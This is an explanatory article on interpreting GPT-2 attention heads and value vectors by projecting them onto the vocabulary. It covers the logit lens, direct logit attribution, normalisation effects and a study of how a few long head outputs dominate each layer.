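# Interpreting attention heads and value vectors in GPT-style language models by the tokens they write to the residual stream

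## What does an attention head do in a GPT-style model?

A GPT-style language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every word or word piece in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the architecture these models use, the transformer. Much of what they do depends on attention heads, components that take information from earlier places in the text and add it to the model's running state at the current place. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 of them. Training adjusts their weights until the whole network predicts text well, but nobody assigns each head a job, so researchers have to work out afterwards what a particular head does. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover the computations inside trained networks. One of its methods, which needs little computation, is to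 convert what a head adds into scores over the vocabulary and see which tokens the head makes more or less likely. The method relies on some simple facts about a transformer's arithmetic, mainly that heads contribute by addition.

### From a prompt to a prediction

Much of the early work on interpreting attention heads used GPT-2, which Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. It came in four sizes, from 12 layers and 117 million parameters to 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Researchers usually call the smallest one "GPT-2 small". It is tiny by current standards, but newer models keep most of its design.

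*VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023), a study of how information moves through GPT-2's attention layers, uses the example prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". The expected continuation is "Tokyo". A tokenizer first splits the prompt into eight tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, built by merging frequent sequences of characters, so a common word gets its own token and a rare one is split into several. The space before a word is usually part of its token. This matters when reading lists of tokens, because " Ralph" with a space can be one token while "Ralph" without it is two, "R" and "alph".

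The model then looks up each token in the embedding matrix $E$, which holds one row of 768 numbers per vocabulary entry, and adds a second learned vector that encodes the token's position. This gives one vector of 768 numbers at every position. Layers only add to this vector, so at any depth it equals the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the source of most of the vocabulary in later work, calls it the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel, because the layers communicate through it and it does no processing of its own. Its individual coordinates have no special meaning, since rotating the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. Reading the 768 numbers one by one is therefore not much use.

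Each layer adds to the residual stream twice, first through attention and then through a feed-forward block:

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x)), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{FF}(\mathrm{LN}(x'))$$

The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It expands the position's vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and maps the result back to 768. LN stands for layer normalisation, which subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. This keeps the numbers in a range that makes training stable.

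After the twelfth layer, the model normalises the residual stream once more and applies the unembedding matrix $U$, which turns the 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, called logits, one for each token. To save parameters, GPT-2 uses the transposed embedding matrix as $U$. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

The model predicts the ninth token using only the final vector at the eighth position. The token there is "of", which by itself doesn't suggest Tokyo. An attention head therefore has to move information about Japan from the fourth position to the eighth, because every other block works on one position at a time.

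### Inside one head

GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, and each head works with vectors of 64 numbers, which is the model's width of 768 divided by 12. This convention comes from *Attention Is All You Need*, where it kept the total computation for many narrow heads close to that for one wide head.

A head owns four weight matrices. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, map 768 numbers down to 64. The fourth, its share of the output matrix $W_O$, maps 64 numbers back up to 768. Write $x_i$ for the normalised residual stream at position $i$, as a row vector. The head first computes a query, a key and a value at every position:

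$$q_i = x_iW_Q, \qquad k_i = x_iW_K, \qquad v_i = x_iW_V$$

It then compares the query at the position it is writing to, the destination, with the key at each possible source:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}$$

The division by 8 keeps the scores from becoming too large. If the components of $q$ and $k$ were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of two 64-number vectors would have variance 64, and scores that large would push the softmax towards putting all its weight on one position. Dividing by 8, the square root of 64, brings the variance back to 1. A mask rules out every position after $i$, because the model must not use text it has yet to predict. A softmax over the remaining scores gives the attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one.

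The last two steps are the ones that matter most for reading a head. It averages the value vectors using the attention weights, and sends the average through its output matrix:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}v_j, \qquad h_i = r_iW_O$$

The head output $h_i$ is the vector this head adds to the residual stream at position $i$. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a head at the final "of" puts a weight of 0.8 on "Japan", 0.15 on "capital" and 0.05 on the rest. Then most of its output comes from the value vector at "Japan", and a little comes from the one at "capital".

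A head that attends to "Japan" reads the residual stream at that position, which may hold more than the word itself. In the first layer, the value vector there depends only on the word and its position. By the tenth layer, the residual stream also contains the output of nine earlier layers, which may have added facts about the country or about the words before it. The head reads only part of this state, because it compresses 768 numbers into a value vector of 64. Elhage and colleagues call value vectors a bottleneck because they are the only way for information to pass from one position to another, and they are much smaller than the residual stream at either position.

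### Splitting the layer into heads

Textbooks and code usually describe the end of an attention layer differently. They concatenate the twelve mixed vectors $r^1, \dots, r^{12}$ into one vector of 768 numbers and multiply it by a single 768 by 768 matrix $W_O$. In this form the layer seems to blend the heads together, so it is not obvious that each head makes its own contribution.

It does, by the ordinary rule for multiplying matrices in blocks. The first 64 rows of $W_O$ only ever multiply numbers from the first head, the next 64 rows only numbers from the second, and so on. Cut $W_O$ into twelve such blocks and

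$$\begin{bmatrix} r^1 & r^2 & \cdots & r^{12}\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 \\ W_O^2 \\ \vdots \\ W_O^{12}\end{bmatrix} = r^1W_O^1 + r^2W_O^2 + \cdots + r^{12}W_O^{12}$$

The two sides are exactly equal. Elhage and colleagues point out that programmers prefer the left-hand side because one large multiplication runs faster than twelve small ones, but that the right-hand side is a better way to think about the model.

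In GPT-2 small, the final residual stream at a position is the sum of the embedding, 144 head outputs, 12 feed-forward outputs and some constant bias terms. One can examine how any one of these terms affects the logits, but the terms depend on one another. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and don't receive each other's output, but a head in layer 9 reads a residual stream that heads in layers 1 to 8 have already written to. A term can therefore matter both for what it adds to the final sum and for how it changes later terms.

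### The OV and QK matrices

Putting the steps of one head together gives

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_jW_VW_O$$

The value and output matrices occur only as a product, which Elhage and colleagues call the OV matrix. This matrix is 768 by 768 with rank at most 64, and it determines what the head writes when it attends to a given position. The query and key matrices also occur only as a product, since the score is $s_{ij} = x_iW_QW_K^\top x_j^\top / 8$. The product $W_QW_K^\top$ is the QK matrix, and it determines where the head attends.

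The 64 numbers in a value vector have no fixed meaning until the head's own output matrix, $W_O$, turns them into a vector in the residual stream. This is because multiplying $W_V$ by a nonzero constant and dividing $W_O$ by the same constant changes the value vector but not the head's output, a symmetry that *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) uses to study how optimisers behave. The same is true if any invertible 64 by 64 matrix replaces the constant.

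*Legible-by-Construction* (2026), which proposes a redesigned attention layer, describes the QK side as already legible, because anyone can plot an attention pattern and look at it, and calls the OV side the "opaque half". That seems right about the pattern, though a plot only shows where a head attended on one text, not why. Reading heads through the vocabulary is supposed to help with the OV side.

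A head as a whole is not a linear function of its inputs, because changing $x_j$ changes the scores, and the softmax then changes the weights everywhere. Elhage and colleagues get around this with a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record every attention weight, then runs again with the attention weights frozen at those values. In the second run $A_{ij}$ is a constant, so the formula for $h_i$ above is linear in the $x_j$. The head output is then exactly a sum over source positions, with position $j$ contributing $A_{ij}v_jW_O$. If $x_j$ is itself the sum of a part $a$ from the embedding and a part $b$ from some earlier head, position $j$ contributes the sum of $A_{ij}aW_VW_O$ and $A_{ij}bW_VW_O$.

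In that paper's toy models, which have only attention layers, freezing the attention weights makes even the final logits linear in the input tokens. GPT-2 also has feed-forward blocks, which stay nonlinear even when attention is frozen. Layer normalisation is a smaller problem. Subtracting the mean and applying the learned weights are fixed operations that can be folded into the neighbouring matrices, which leaves only the division by the standard deviation. That division rescales the whole vector, so it preserves the direction of a contribution but makes sizes hard to compare between layers. Biases hardly matter for this purpose because attention weights sum to one, so a bias on the values adds the same vector to the head's output whatever the head attends to.

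### Newer models

Most of this still applies to current architectures. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes models with a residual stream of 2,880 numbers and 64 heads per layer, each still 64 numbers wide. It notes that, like GPT-2, they place normalisation before each block. *Breakdown of Autoregressive Multi-Step Reasoning Under Concentrated vs. Diffuse Attention Head Dropout* (2026), which switches off heads in two recent models, writes the attention layer as the same sum over heads, each with its own block of $W_O$.

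Three changes in newer models affect how heads are interpreted. First, the gpt-oss models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. They have 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so each group of eight heads uses the same value vectors. On the OV side, the heads in a group differ only in their output matrices, which can turn one value vector into eight quite different additions to the residual stream. Second, many newer models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, instead of adding a position vector at the start. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* notes that this rotation applies only to queries and keys, so the OV matrix is unchanged, while the QK matrix varies with the distance between the two positions. Third, the softmax in models like gpt-oss has an extra learned term in its denominator, so a head's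 attention weights can sum to less than one and the head can attend to almost nothing.

### Two things called "value vector"

The literature uses the term in a second sense, and the two are easy to confuse because researchers read both through the vocabulary. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, wrote the output of a feed-forward block as a weighted sum,

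$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_{m} c_m(x)\, w_m$$

where each $w_m$ is a row of the block's second weight matrix and the coefficient $c_m(x)$ depends on the input. They call the rows value vectors. GPT-2 small has 3,072 in each layer, about 36,000 in all. Training fixes them, and only the coefficients change from one text to the next. One such row in GPT-2 gives its highest scores to tokens like "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", whatever the prompt.

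The model computes attention value vectors from the prompt. Katz and Belinkov call them dynamic memory because the model creates them as it processes the text and recalls them at later positions. Our eight-token prompt produces 144 × 8 = 1,152 of them in GPT-2 small, and another prompt would produce different ones. They are also shorter than feed-forward value vectors, with 64 numbers instead of 768, and $W_O$ has to map them into the residual stream's space, where feed-forward value vectors already are. From here on, "value vector" without qualification means the attention kind.

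### Ablation and patching

To test whether the model relies on what a head adds, researchers can ablate the head, which means replacing its output and seeing how the prediction changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over many texts, so it removes only what varies with the input, while zero ablation also removes the average (*Thinking Sparks!*, 2025). Resample ablation uses the head's output from another, randomly drawn text, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds a version that uses a constant found by optimisation. Any of these can also change where later heads attend. To prevent that, *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) held all attention weights at their recorded values while ablating heads. In its experiments, the results were similar with or without this step.

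Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which one saves an internal vector from a run on "The Louvre is in", inserts it into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and measures the change in the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". Since the prompts differ only in the landmark, the test picks out components that handle the landmark and leaves out those that would do the same for both prompts. Patching from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching the other way tests whether the component is necessary. The two tests can give different answers. If either of two heads can do a job alone, corrupting one of them changes nothing, though restoring either one brings the behaviour back. A finer variant, path patching, lets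 the inserted vector reach only one chosen later component. This separates a head's direct effect on the logits from its indirect effect through the layers that read what it wrote.

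## How is a head's output turned into a list of tokens?

A GPT-style model applies its unembedding matrix $U$ only to the final residual stream, but the matrix accepts any vector of the same length. nostalgebraist's blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020) applied it to residual streams from the middle of GPT-2, found that the results were often readable, and named the method the logit lens. Researchers use the same method to read a single head's output as a list of tokens.

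### The logit lens

Write $z_i^\ell$ for the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, before any normalisation. The logit lens computes

$$\mathrm{lens}_i^\ell = \mathrm{LN}_f(z_i^\ell)\,U$$

where $\mathrm{LN}_f$ is the model's final layer normalisation. At the last layer this is just the model's prediction. At an earlier layer it is the prediction the model would make if it skipped all the layers that remain.

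In the post's main example, nostalgebraist runs a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper through the 48-layer version of GPT-2. After "an aut", the top token is first "oreceptor" and changes in later layers to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the top token is "million" for a while and then becomes a comma (the real text continues with "billion"). The earliest layers tend to give nonsense or words of roughly the right kind. By the middle layers, the model's final top token is usually already high in the list.

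The lens shows only part of what the activations contain, as nostalgebraist points out. In one example, nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". The model predicts the second "plasma" correctly, but the word is far down the list until the last few layers. The information needed to copy it must have been somewhere in the network before that.

It is a little surprising that the lens works, because a model could rotate its residual stream at every layer, undo the rotation later and make exactly the same predictions, while the lens would give gibberish in between. nostalgebraist's explanation is that the model tends to make many small changes in one shared space, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and training penalises large weights. This isn't guaranteed, so some researchers train a correction for each layer before applying $U$.

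The logit lens projects the sum of everything written to the residual stream so far. If "Tokyo" moves up the list between layers 8 and 9 of GPT-2 small, any of the twelve heads in layer 9 could be responsible, and so could the feed-forward block. To find out which, we have to project each one's output separately.

### From the whole stream to one head

A head output $h_i$ is also a vector of 768 numbers, so $h_iU$ gives one score for each of the 50,257 tokens. Because the head output is a weighted sum over source positions, the scores split in the same way:

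$$h_iU = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,v_jW_OU = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,x_jW_VW_OU$$

The term for source position $j$ is that position's share of the head's scores. It combines the attention weight, which depends on both positions, with a list of scores that depends only on the source. (Leaving out the prompt and projecting the weights $W_VW_O$ themselves is a separate method.)

In a small example with invented numbers, the residual stream has three coordinates, the head's value vectors have two, and the vocabulary has four tokens. At the end of "The capital of Japan is the city of", the head puts a weight of 0.7 on "Japan", whose value vector is (2, 0), and 0.3 on "capital", whose value vector is (0, 1). The two rows of $W_O$ are (0.5, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0.5).

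The weighted average of the value vectors is $0.7 \times (2, 0) + 0.3 \times (0, 1) = (1.4, 0.3)$. The output matrix turns this into

$$h = 1.4 \times (0.5, 1, 0) + 0.3 \times (1, 0, 0.5) = (1,\ 1.4,\ 0.15)$$

The score of each token is the dot product of this vector with the token's unembedding vector, which is its column of $U$.

| Token | Unembedding vector | Share from "Japan" | Share from "capital" | Head's score |
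|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | (1, 1, 0) | 2.1 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| city | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Paris | (1, −1, 0) | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| the | (−1, 0, 0) | −0.7 | −0.3 | −1.0 |

So the head promotes "Tokyo", and "Japan" supplies 2.1 of the 2.4. That is 88 per cent of the score, though "Japan" receives 70 per cent of the attention, so attention weights alone don't measure how much a position contributes. "Capital" raises "Tokyo" and "Paris" by the same 0.3, so the head's preference for "Tokyo" over "Paris" comes entirely from "Japan".

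If only one token matters, one can skip the full list and multiply $W_O$ by that token's unembedding vector. The result is the same size as the value vectors, so one can take its dot product with each of them. For "Tokyo" the result is (1.5, 1). Its dot product with the value vector for "Japan" is 3, and multiplying by 0.7 gives 2.1, as before. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, calculate shares this way for every head and every position of a prompt after a single run of the model.

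### What to do about normalisation

The example so far leaves out the final normalisation, as many papers do in their formulas. For example, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, omits it from its description of the transformer for simplicity. In an actual calculation, the results depend on whether one applies the normalisation.

For example, suppose the rest of the toy model has added (3, 2.6, 3.85) to the residual stream, so that adding the head's (1, 1.4, 0.15) gives a final vector of (4, 4, 4). Suppose the model also uses RMSNorm, a simpler variant of layer normalisation that divides a vector by the square root of the mean of its squared coordinates. For (4, 4, 4), this divisor is 4.

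One option is to normalise the head output as if it were the whole residual stream. This divides the output by its own size, which happens to be very close to 1, so the scores barely change. But this loses the size of what the head wrote, so a head that wrote (0.1, 0.14, 0.015), a tenth as much in the same direction, would get exactly the same scores. The sum of these scores over heads is also meaningless.

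The other option is to record the divisor from the full run, 4, and divide every component by it. The head then adds 0.6 to the logit of "Tokyo" and the rest of the model adds 1.4, which sum to the model's actual logit of 2.0. Interpretability researchers call this direct logit attribution. It doesn't measure what would happen without the head. If we delete the head's output, the residual stream becomes (3, 2.6, 3.85) and the divisor falls from 4 to about 3.19, which raises the rest of the model's contribution from 1.4 to 1.75. The logit of "Tokyo" therefore falls from 2.0 to 1.75, a drop of 0.25 instead of 0.6.

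Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how large this discrepancy is in GPT-2 small. With $z$ for the final residual stream, they define a head's direct effect as

$$\mathrm{LN}_f(z)\,U - \mathrm{LN}_f(z - h)\,U$$

and compare it with the attribution obtained from the recorded scale. Writing $\sigma$ for the divisor, a little algebra gives the gap between the two:

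$$(z-h)\,U\left(\frac{1}{\sigma(z-h)} - \frac{1}{\sigma(z)}\right)$$

One head out of 144 changes the divisor only slightly, but that change multiplies the score of everything else in the model, so the effect is not necessarily small compared with the head's own contribution.

On 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the attribution's average error over all heads was about 49 per cent of the average size of the direct effect, with a confidence interval from 30 to 66 per cent. Baroni and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 small so that a fixed number replaced the standard deviation in every normalisation. The error in that model was zero, as expected, while a control model that they fine-tuned with the normalisation intact had an error of 58 per cent. These figures are for the raw logit of the correct token. Some of the error could be a shift that affects all tokens equally, which wouldn't change the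 probabilities, so comparisons between tokens may be more accurate than the figures suggest. The comparison in the toy example is still well off, because the attribution gives "Tokyo" a lead of 0.7 over "Paris", but deleting the head changes the gap by only 0.37.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu, Gurnee and colleagues, 2024) reports feed-forward neurons that affect the logits through the normalisation. They write almost entirely in directions that $U$ ignores, so their own token scores are close to zero, but they make the residual stream longer. The normalisation then scales all the logits down, which makes the prediction less confident. Direct logit attribution with a recorded scale assigns these neurons almost no effect on the logits. The paper's examples are neurons, but the arithmetic would allow a head to do the same.

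### The other parts of layer normalisation, and biases

Besides dividing, GPT-2's layer normalisation subtracts the mean, multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned bias. The subtraction and the weights act on each head's output separately, and leaving them out can reorder the list. If the toy model used layer normalisation, subtracting the mean would turn the head output into (0.15, 0.55, −0.70), and "city" would fall from second place to last. With 768 coordinates instead of three, subtracting the mean removes a much smaller part of the space, so the effect is normally milder. The learned weights can matter more because they stretch some directions and shrink others. nostalgebraist's original plots left out the weights, and a follow-up notebook in 2021 used a variant of the decoding step that made some models much easier to read.

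The final normalisation's learned bias doesn't come from any head, and it adds the same scores to the final prediction whatever the text. Applying the complete normalisation to each head's output adds these scores to every head's list, so a few of the same tokens may appear near the top for heads that have nothing in common. The usual solution is to treat the bias as a separate component.

The attention layer's output bias needs the same treatment. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* points out that all heads in a layer share this bias, since their outputs are summed anyway, so it can't be attributed to any one head. Each head has its own value biases, which add a constant to its output. An analyst can subtract that constant to isolate the part of the output that depends on the text.

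### Scores, probabilities and pairs of tokens

One can show the scores in several ways. Zhang and colleagues define vocabulary projection with a softmax, which gives each token a probability. This keeps the tokens in the same order, but the percentages are hard to interpret. In the example, a softmax gives "Tokyo" 83 per cent with the unscaled scores and 40 per cent with the scores divided by 4. The model's own probability for "Tokyo" is 64 per cent, and neither of the head's figures is a part of it, because heads' contributions add up as logits, not as probabilities. A softmax also hides the sign. With the unscaled scores, "Paris" gets 5 per cent although its score is negative.

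Raw scores keep the sign, but their zero point is arbitrary. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a head that raised the logits of all 50,257 tokens by 5 would not change the prediction. Researchers therefore often subtract the average score over the vocabulary. The average in the example is 0.29, so the score for "city" drops from 0.15 to −0.14. The head makes "city" slightly less likely relative to a typical token, although its raw score is positive.

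The tokens at the bottom of the list can also show what a head does. A head that wrote the negative of our vector would have "the" and "Paris" at the top, with scores of 1.0 and 0.4, and "Tokyo" at the bottom with −2.4. Anyone who printed only the top tokens would see two loosely related words and miss that the head mainly lowers the score of "Tokyo". GPT-2 small has heads like this, which lower the score of a name they attend to.

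Many questions can be answered by comparing a head's output on just two tokens. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models the false statement "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. The model can answer "Warsaw" from memory or "London" from the prompt. For each of the 384 heads in the Pythia-1.4b model, they multiplied the head's mixed value vector by its block of $W_O$, took the dot products with the unembedding vectors of the two cities, and subtracted one from the other. Over 200 prompts, the memorised city consistently had the larger dot product for some heads, and the city in the prompt did for others.

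Yu and colleagues then tested the result by taking one head that favoured the memorised answer and multiplying its value vectors by −0.7. On the prompts they had used for tuning, this switched 86 per cent of the memorised answers to the city in the prompt. Pushing the model towards the memorised answer was harder, so a head's score was not a reliable guide to how much control the head gives in both directions.

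The difference between two tokens' scores has no arbitrary zero point, because anything added to both cancels. In our example, this also removes the 0.3 that "capital" adds to both cities, even though it helps to make the next word a capital city. Nanda's glossary treats this as an advantage in its own example, where a model has to choose between two names in a sentence. The difference isolates that choice from the easier job of recognising that a name comes next, so it would be the wrong measure for someone studying the easier job.

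Logit differences also convert easily into probability ratios. Adding $d$ to the gap between two tokens' logits multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^d$. At the model's actual scale, our head adds 0.7 to the gap between "Tokyo" and "Paris", which doubles the ratio. The unscaled scores would have given 2.8, or a factor of 16.

### A ranked list and a contribution

Vocabulary projection and direct logit attribution both involve multiplying by $U$. Vocabulary projection uses the result to rank the tokens that a vector most resembles, while direct logit attribution measures how much each component added to a chosen token's logit.

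A token's rank in a head's list doesn't determine how much the head adds to that token's logit. The weak head that wrote (0.1, 0.14, 0.015) has the same ranked list as our example head, with "Tokyo" at the top, but contributes a tenth as much. A head that writes (3, −0.5, 4) has scores of 4 for "city", 3.5 for "Paris", 2.5 for "Tokyo" and −3 for "the". "Tokyo" comes third, yet this head adds slightly more to its logit than our example head does. It also adds 1 more to "Paris" than to "Tokyo", so it lowers the logit of "Tokyo", the right answer, relative to that of "Paris".

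A token's score is a dot product, so it depends on the length of the token's unembedding vector as well as its direction. A token with a long unembedding vector can therefore reach the top or bottom of many lists without closely resembling any of the head outputs used to make them.

Neither method covers what a head does through later layers. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes the split compactly. If $R(h)$ is everything the later blocks compute after the head has written $h$, then, normalisation aside,

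$$\text{logits} = hU + R(h)\,U$$

The first term is the direct effect, and the second contains the indirect effect. A head in layer 2 may affect the answer only by changing where a head in layer 9 attends. Its direct contribution to the answer could then be close to zero, and its list of tokens could be meaningless, even though deleting it would ruin the prediction.

How much this matters in practice depends on the task. Some models follow a user's instruction even when it conflicts with the system prompt, the instructions set by whoever deploys the model. Zeng and colleagues used direct attribution to decide which heads to change in such models. For each head, they added up the shares of the positions in each instruction, measured on the first token the model was about to write. Where the user's instruction had the larger total, they scaled up the value vectors of the system prompt's instruction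 and scaled down those of the user's. In one setting, this raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, obeyed the system prompt from 6.8 per cent to 83.5 per cent. Changing a random half of the heads gave 58.6 per cent, and changing only the heads they had not selected by attribution gave 5.4 per cent.

They also tried choosing heads with a gradient, which includes effects through later layers, and got 83.8 per cent. Including these indirect effects made no visible difference for this purpose. Changing every head gave 83.9 per cent, which weakens the evidence for picking heads carefully. Selection mainly reduced breakdowns, with the output collapsing in 0.02 per cent of cases instead of 0.29 per cent.

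Zhang and colleagues rate vocabulary projection as requiring little compute but providing only correlational evidence, and recommend using methods of this kind to generate hypotheses that interventions can then test. They also warn that the projection assumes a component writes in the same space that $U$ reads, which can be false, particularly for components inside a layer.

### What changes in newer models

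GPT-2 reuses its embedding matrix as $U$, so a head that copied the embedding of "Japan" unchanged would give "Japan" a high score whether or not the model was about to predict it. Many later models, including GPT-3, learn the two matrices separately, so a word's embedding and unembedding can point in different directions, and a copied input may not appear in the list. Nanda argues that separate matrices make more sense because a shared matrix imposes a symmetry between inputs and outputs, even though "The" often follows a full stop and a full stop rarely follows "The".

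RMSNorm, which has replaced layer normalisation in many models, is simpler to account for because it doesn't subtract a mean or add a bias, leaving only the learned weights and the divisor. The divisor still depends on the whole residual stream, and the problem Baroni and colleagues measured in GPT-2 remains in principle.

With grouped-query attention, the formula for a source position's share still holds, but a value vector has a separate list of tokens for each head in the group that shares it. The tokens it promotes therefore depend on which head uses it. Sharing also limits interventions. Zeng and colleagues could not edit a value vector for only one head, so they edited it whenever attribution picked at least one head in the group.

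A more serious change is where the normalisation goes. The method relies on the model adding the head outputs to the residual stream as they are. Some transformers normalise the output of the attention layer as they write it. The glossary gives BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, and OPT-350M as examples. If the layer normalises its output before the addition, what reaches the residual stream is, leaving aside learned weights and biases,

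$$\frac{h^1 + h^2 + \cdots + h^{12}}{\sigma(h^1 + h^2 + \cdots + h^{12})}$$

and the divisor depends on all twelve heads. Doubling the output of one head now shrinks the contributions of the other eleven. An analyst can record this divisor too and treat it as a constant, which restores a sum over heads for that one prompt. If the model instead normalises after the addition, the divisor rescales everything that earlier layers wrote as well, and a head's contribution has to pass through every later normalisation before it reaches $U$.

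## What do heads and value vectors promote while a prompt is processed?

With 144 or more heads to choose from, it is easy to find one whose token list on a given prompt looks meaningful. Katz and Belinkov (2023) tried to be more systematic by projecting the heads and value vectors of GPT-2 medium on 100 prompts and measuring how much the token lists agree with one another and with the model's prediction. Earlier studies had mostly projected fixed weights or the output of a whole attention layer, and had largely overlooked value vectors, although these carry all the information that moves between positions.

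### Comparing two lists of tokens

GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters and 24 layers, with 16 heads per layer. Its residual stream has 1,024 numbers, so each head still works with 64. Katz and Belinkov took their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements such as "The capital of Norway is", which should continue with "Oslo". GPT-2 medium gets only about 8 per cent of CounterFact right, and often predicts a function word like "the" instead. They therefore used 100 randomly selected prompts that the model answers correctly, and recorded its internal vectors at the step where it predicts the answer.

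To compare two vectors $a$ and $b$, they applied the logit lens to each, including the final layer normalisation, and took the $k$ highest-scoring tokens. Write $T_k(a)$ for that set of tokens. The overlap score, which they borrowed from earlier work on projecting weights, is

$$I_k(a, b) = \frac{|T_k(a) \cap T_k(b)|}{k}$$

The scores use $k = 50$, so a score of 0.2 means that the two lists share 10 tokens. Two random sets of 50 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary would share $50 \times 50 / 50{,}257$ tokens on average, or about 0.05, which gives a score of 0.001. Two random vectors score slightly higher, at 0.002, because the decoding step favours some tokens whatever the input.

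Even a modest overlap is therefore far above chance. But random vectors are an easy baseline to beat, because the real vectors all come from a model answering similar questions, and some tokens may rank high on every prompt. Comparing a head's list on one prompt with the layer's output on a different prompt would show how much of the overlap comes from such tokens.

### Why the output matrix has to come first

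A head's mixed value vector $r$ has 64 numbers, too few to multiply by $U$, so Katz and Belinkov projected it in two ways. In the direct version, they placed the 64 numbers in that head's slot in a vector of 1,024 zeros and applied the logit lens. In the other, they multiplied $r$ by the head's block of $W_O$ and then applied the lens, which gives the projection of the head output $h$. They compared each version with the attention layer's output, the residual stream after the whole layer, and the model's final output.

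The direct version showed no alignment with any of the three. With $W_O$, the heads' lists overlapped with all of them. The overlap was low in the first four to six layers, rose with depth, and dropped somewhat in the last few. Studies of feed-forward blocks had found a similar curve, and Katz and Belinkov say that nobody yet fully understands the low scores in the early layers.

The failure without $W_O$ is expected given the architecture, because the 64 numbers have no fixed meaning until $W_O$ acts on them. Nothing in training aligns the coordinates of $r$ with the same-numbered coordinates of the residual stream. Katz and Belinkov describe the 64 numbers as coefficients for the rows of $W_O$. Each number sets how much of one row the head adds to the residual stream, and the rows can be read as tokens. One therefore multiplies a value vector by $W_O$ before projecting it.

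The overlap with $W_O$ is more informative, at least when the comparison is with the final output. On these prompts, many heads in the later layers of GPT-2 medium write vectors whose top tokens are also near the top of the prediction. This need not have happened, because a head could write only information that later heads use, in directions unrelated to the next token.

### A few long vectors dominate

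The lengths (norms) of the head outputs varied a good deal across prompts, so Katz and Belinkov ranked the heads in each layer by the length of $h$ on each prompt and measured the overlap again. Only the few longest head outputs shared many tokens with the layer's attention output. The longest one also overlapped with the residual stream after the layer and with the final output. Katz and Belinkov conclude that an attention layer works as a "selective association gate", which makes the outputs of a few heads much larger than the others and so determines which heads' tokens reach the residual stream.

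Part of this result is unavoidable, because the attention output is the sum of the head outputs, and a sum resembles its longest terms. Suppose 16 head outputs are all at right angles to each other. If they have equal length, each has a cosine of 0.25 with the sum. If one is three times as long as the others, its cosine is $3/\sqrt{24}$, or 0.61, and the rest fall to 0.20. This would be true of random vectors as well. Katz and Belinkov found that the lengths in GPT-2 are uneven enough for a few heads to dominate. The overlap with the final output doesn't follow from the arithmetic in the same way, since many other components contribute to that output.

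"Gate" is also misleading because GPT-2 has no separate mechanism that turns heads up and down. A head's attention weights sum to one, so the length of its output depends on which value vectors it attends to and what $W_O$ does to them. A head can write little only by attending to positions whose value vectors are short or cancel each other out.

The curves were similar for GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and for CounterFact prompts that Katz and Belinkov had not filtered for correct answers. In the logit lens, the final prediction has a high probability from around the middle layers on when the model answers correctly, but on other prompts, where the prediction is mostly a function word, it has a moderate probability from earlier layers on.

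### Which value vectors give a head its tokens?

Katz and Belinkov also compared each head's output with the value vectors that go into it, again after multiplying by $W_O$. The value vectors with the highest attention weights shared the most tokens with their head. From about the fourth layer onwards, all but the top one to three value vectors had almost no overlap with the head. This held for heads in general, and no particular heads stood out after the first few layers.

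The study is unclear about how it ranked the value vectors. The main text gives attention weight as the criterion, but the caption of the fuller plot behind the same result gives the norm. This matters because a position's share of the head output depends on both. Ranking by the length of the whole product, $A_{ij}v_jW_O$, would have accounted for both.

As with the heads, some overlap is inevitable, because a weighted average resembles whatever gets most of the weight. The overlap shows that attention on these prompts, the longest of which had 14 tokens, is concentrated on very few positions. A head processing a document of thousands of tokens can spread its attention over many more positions, so its list may not resemble that of any single value vector.

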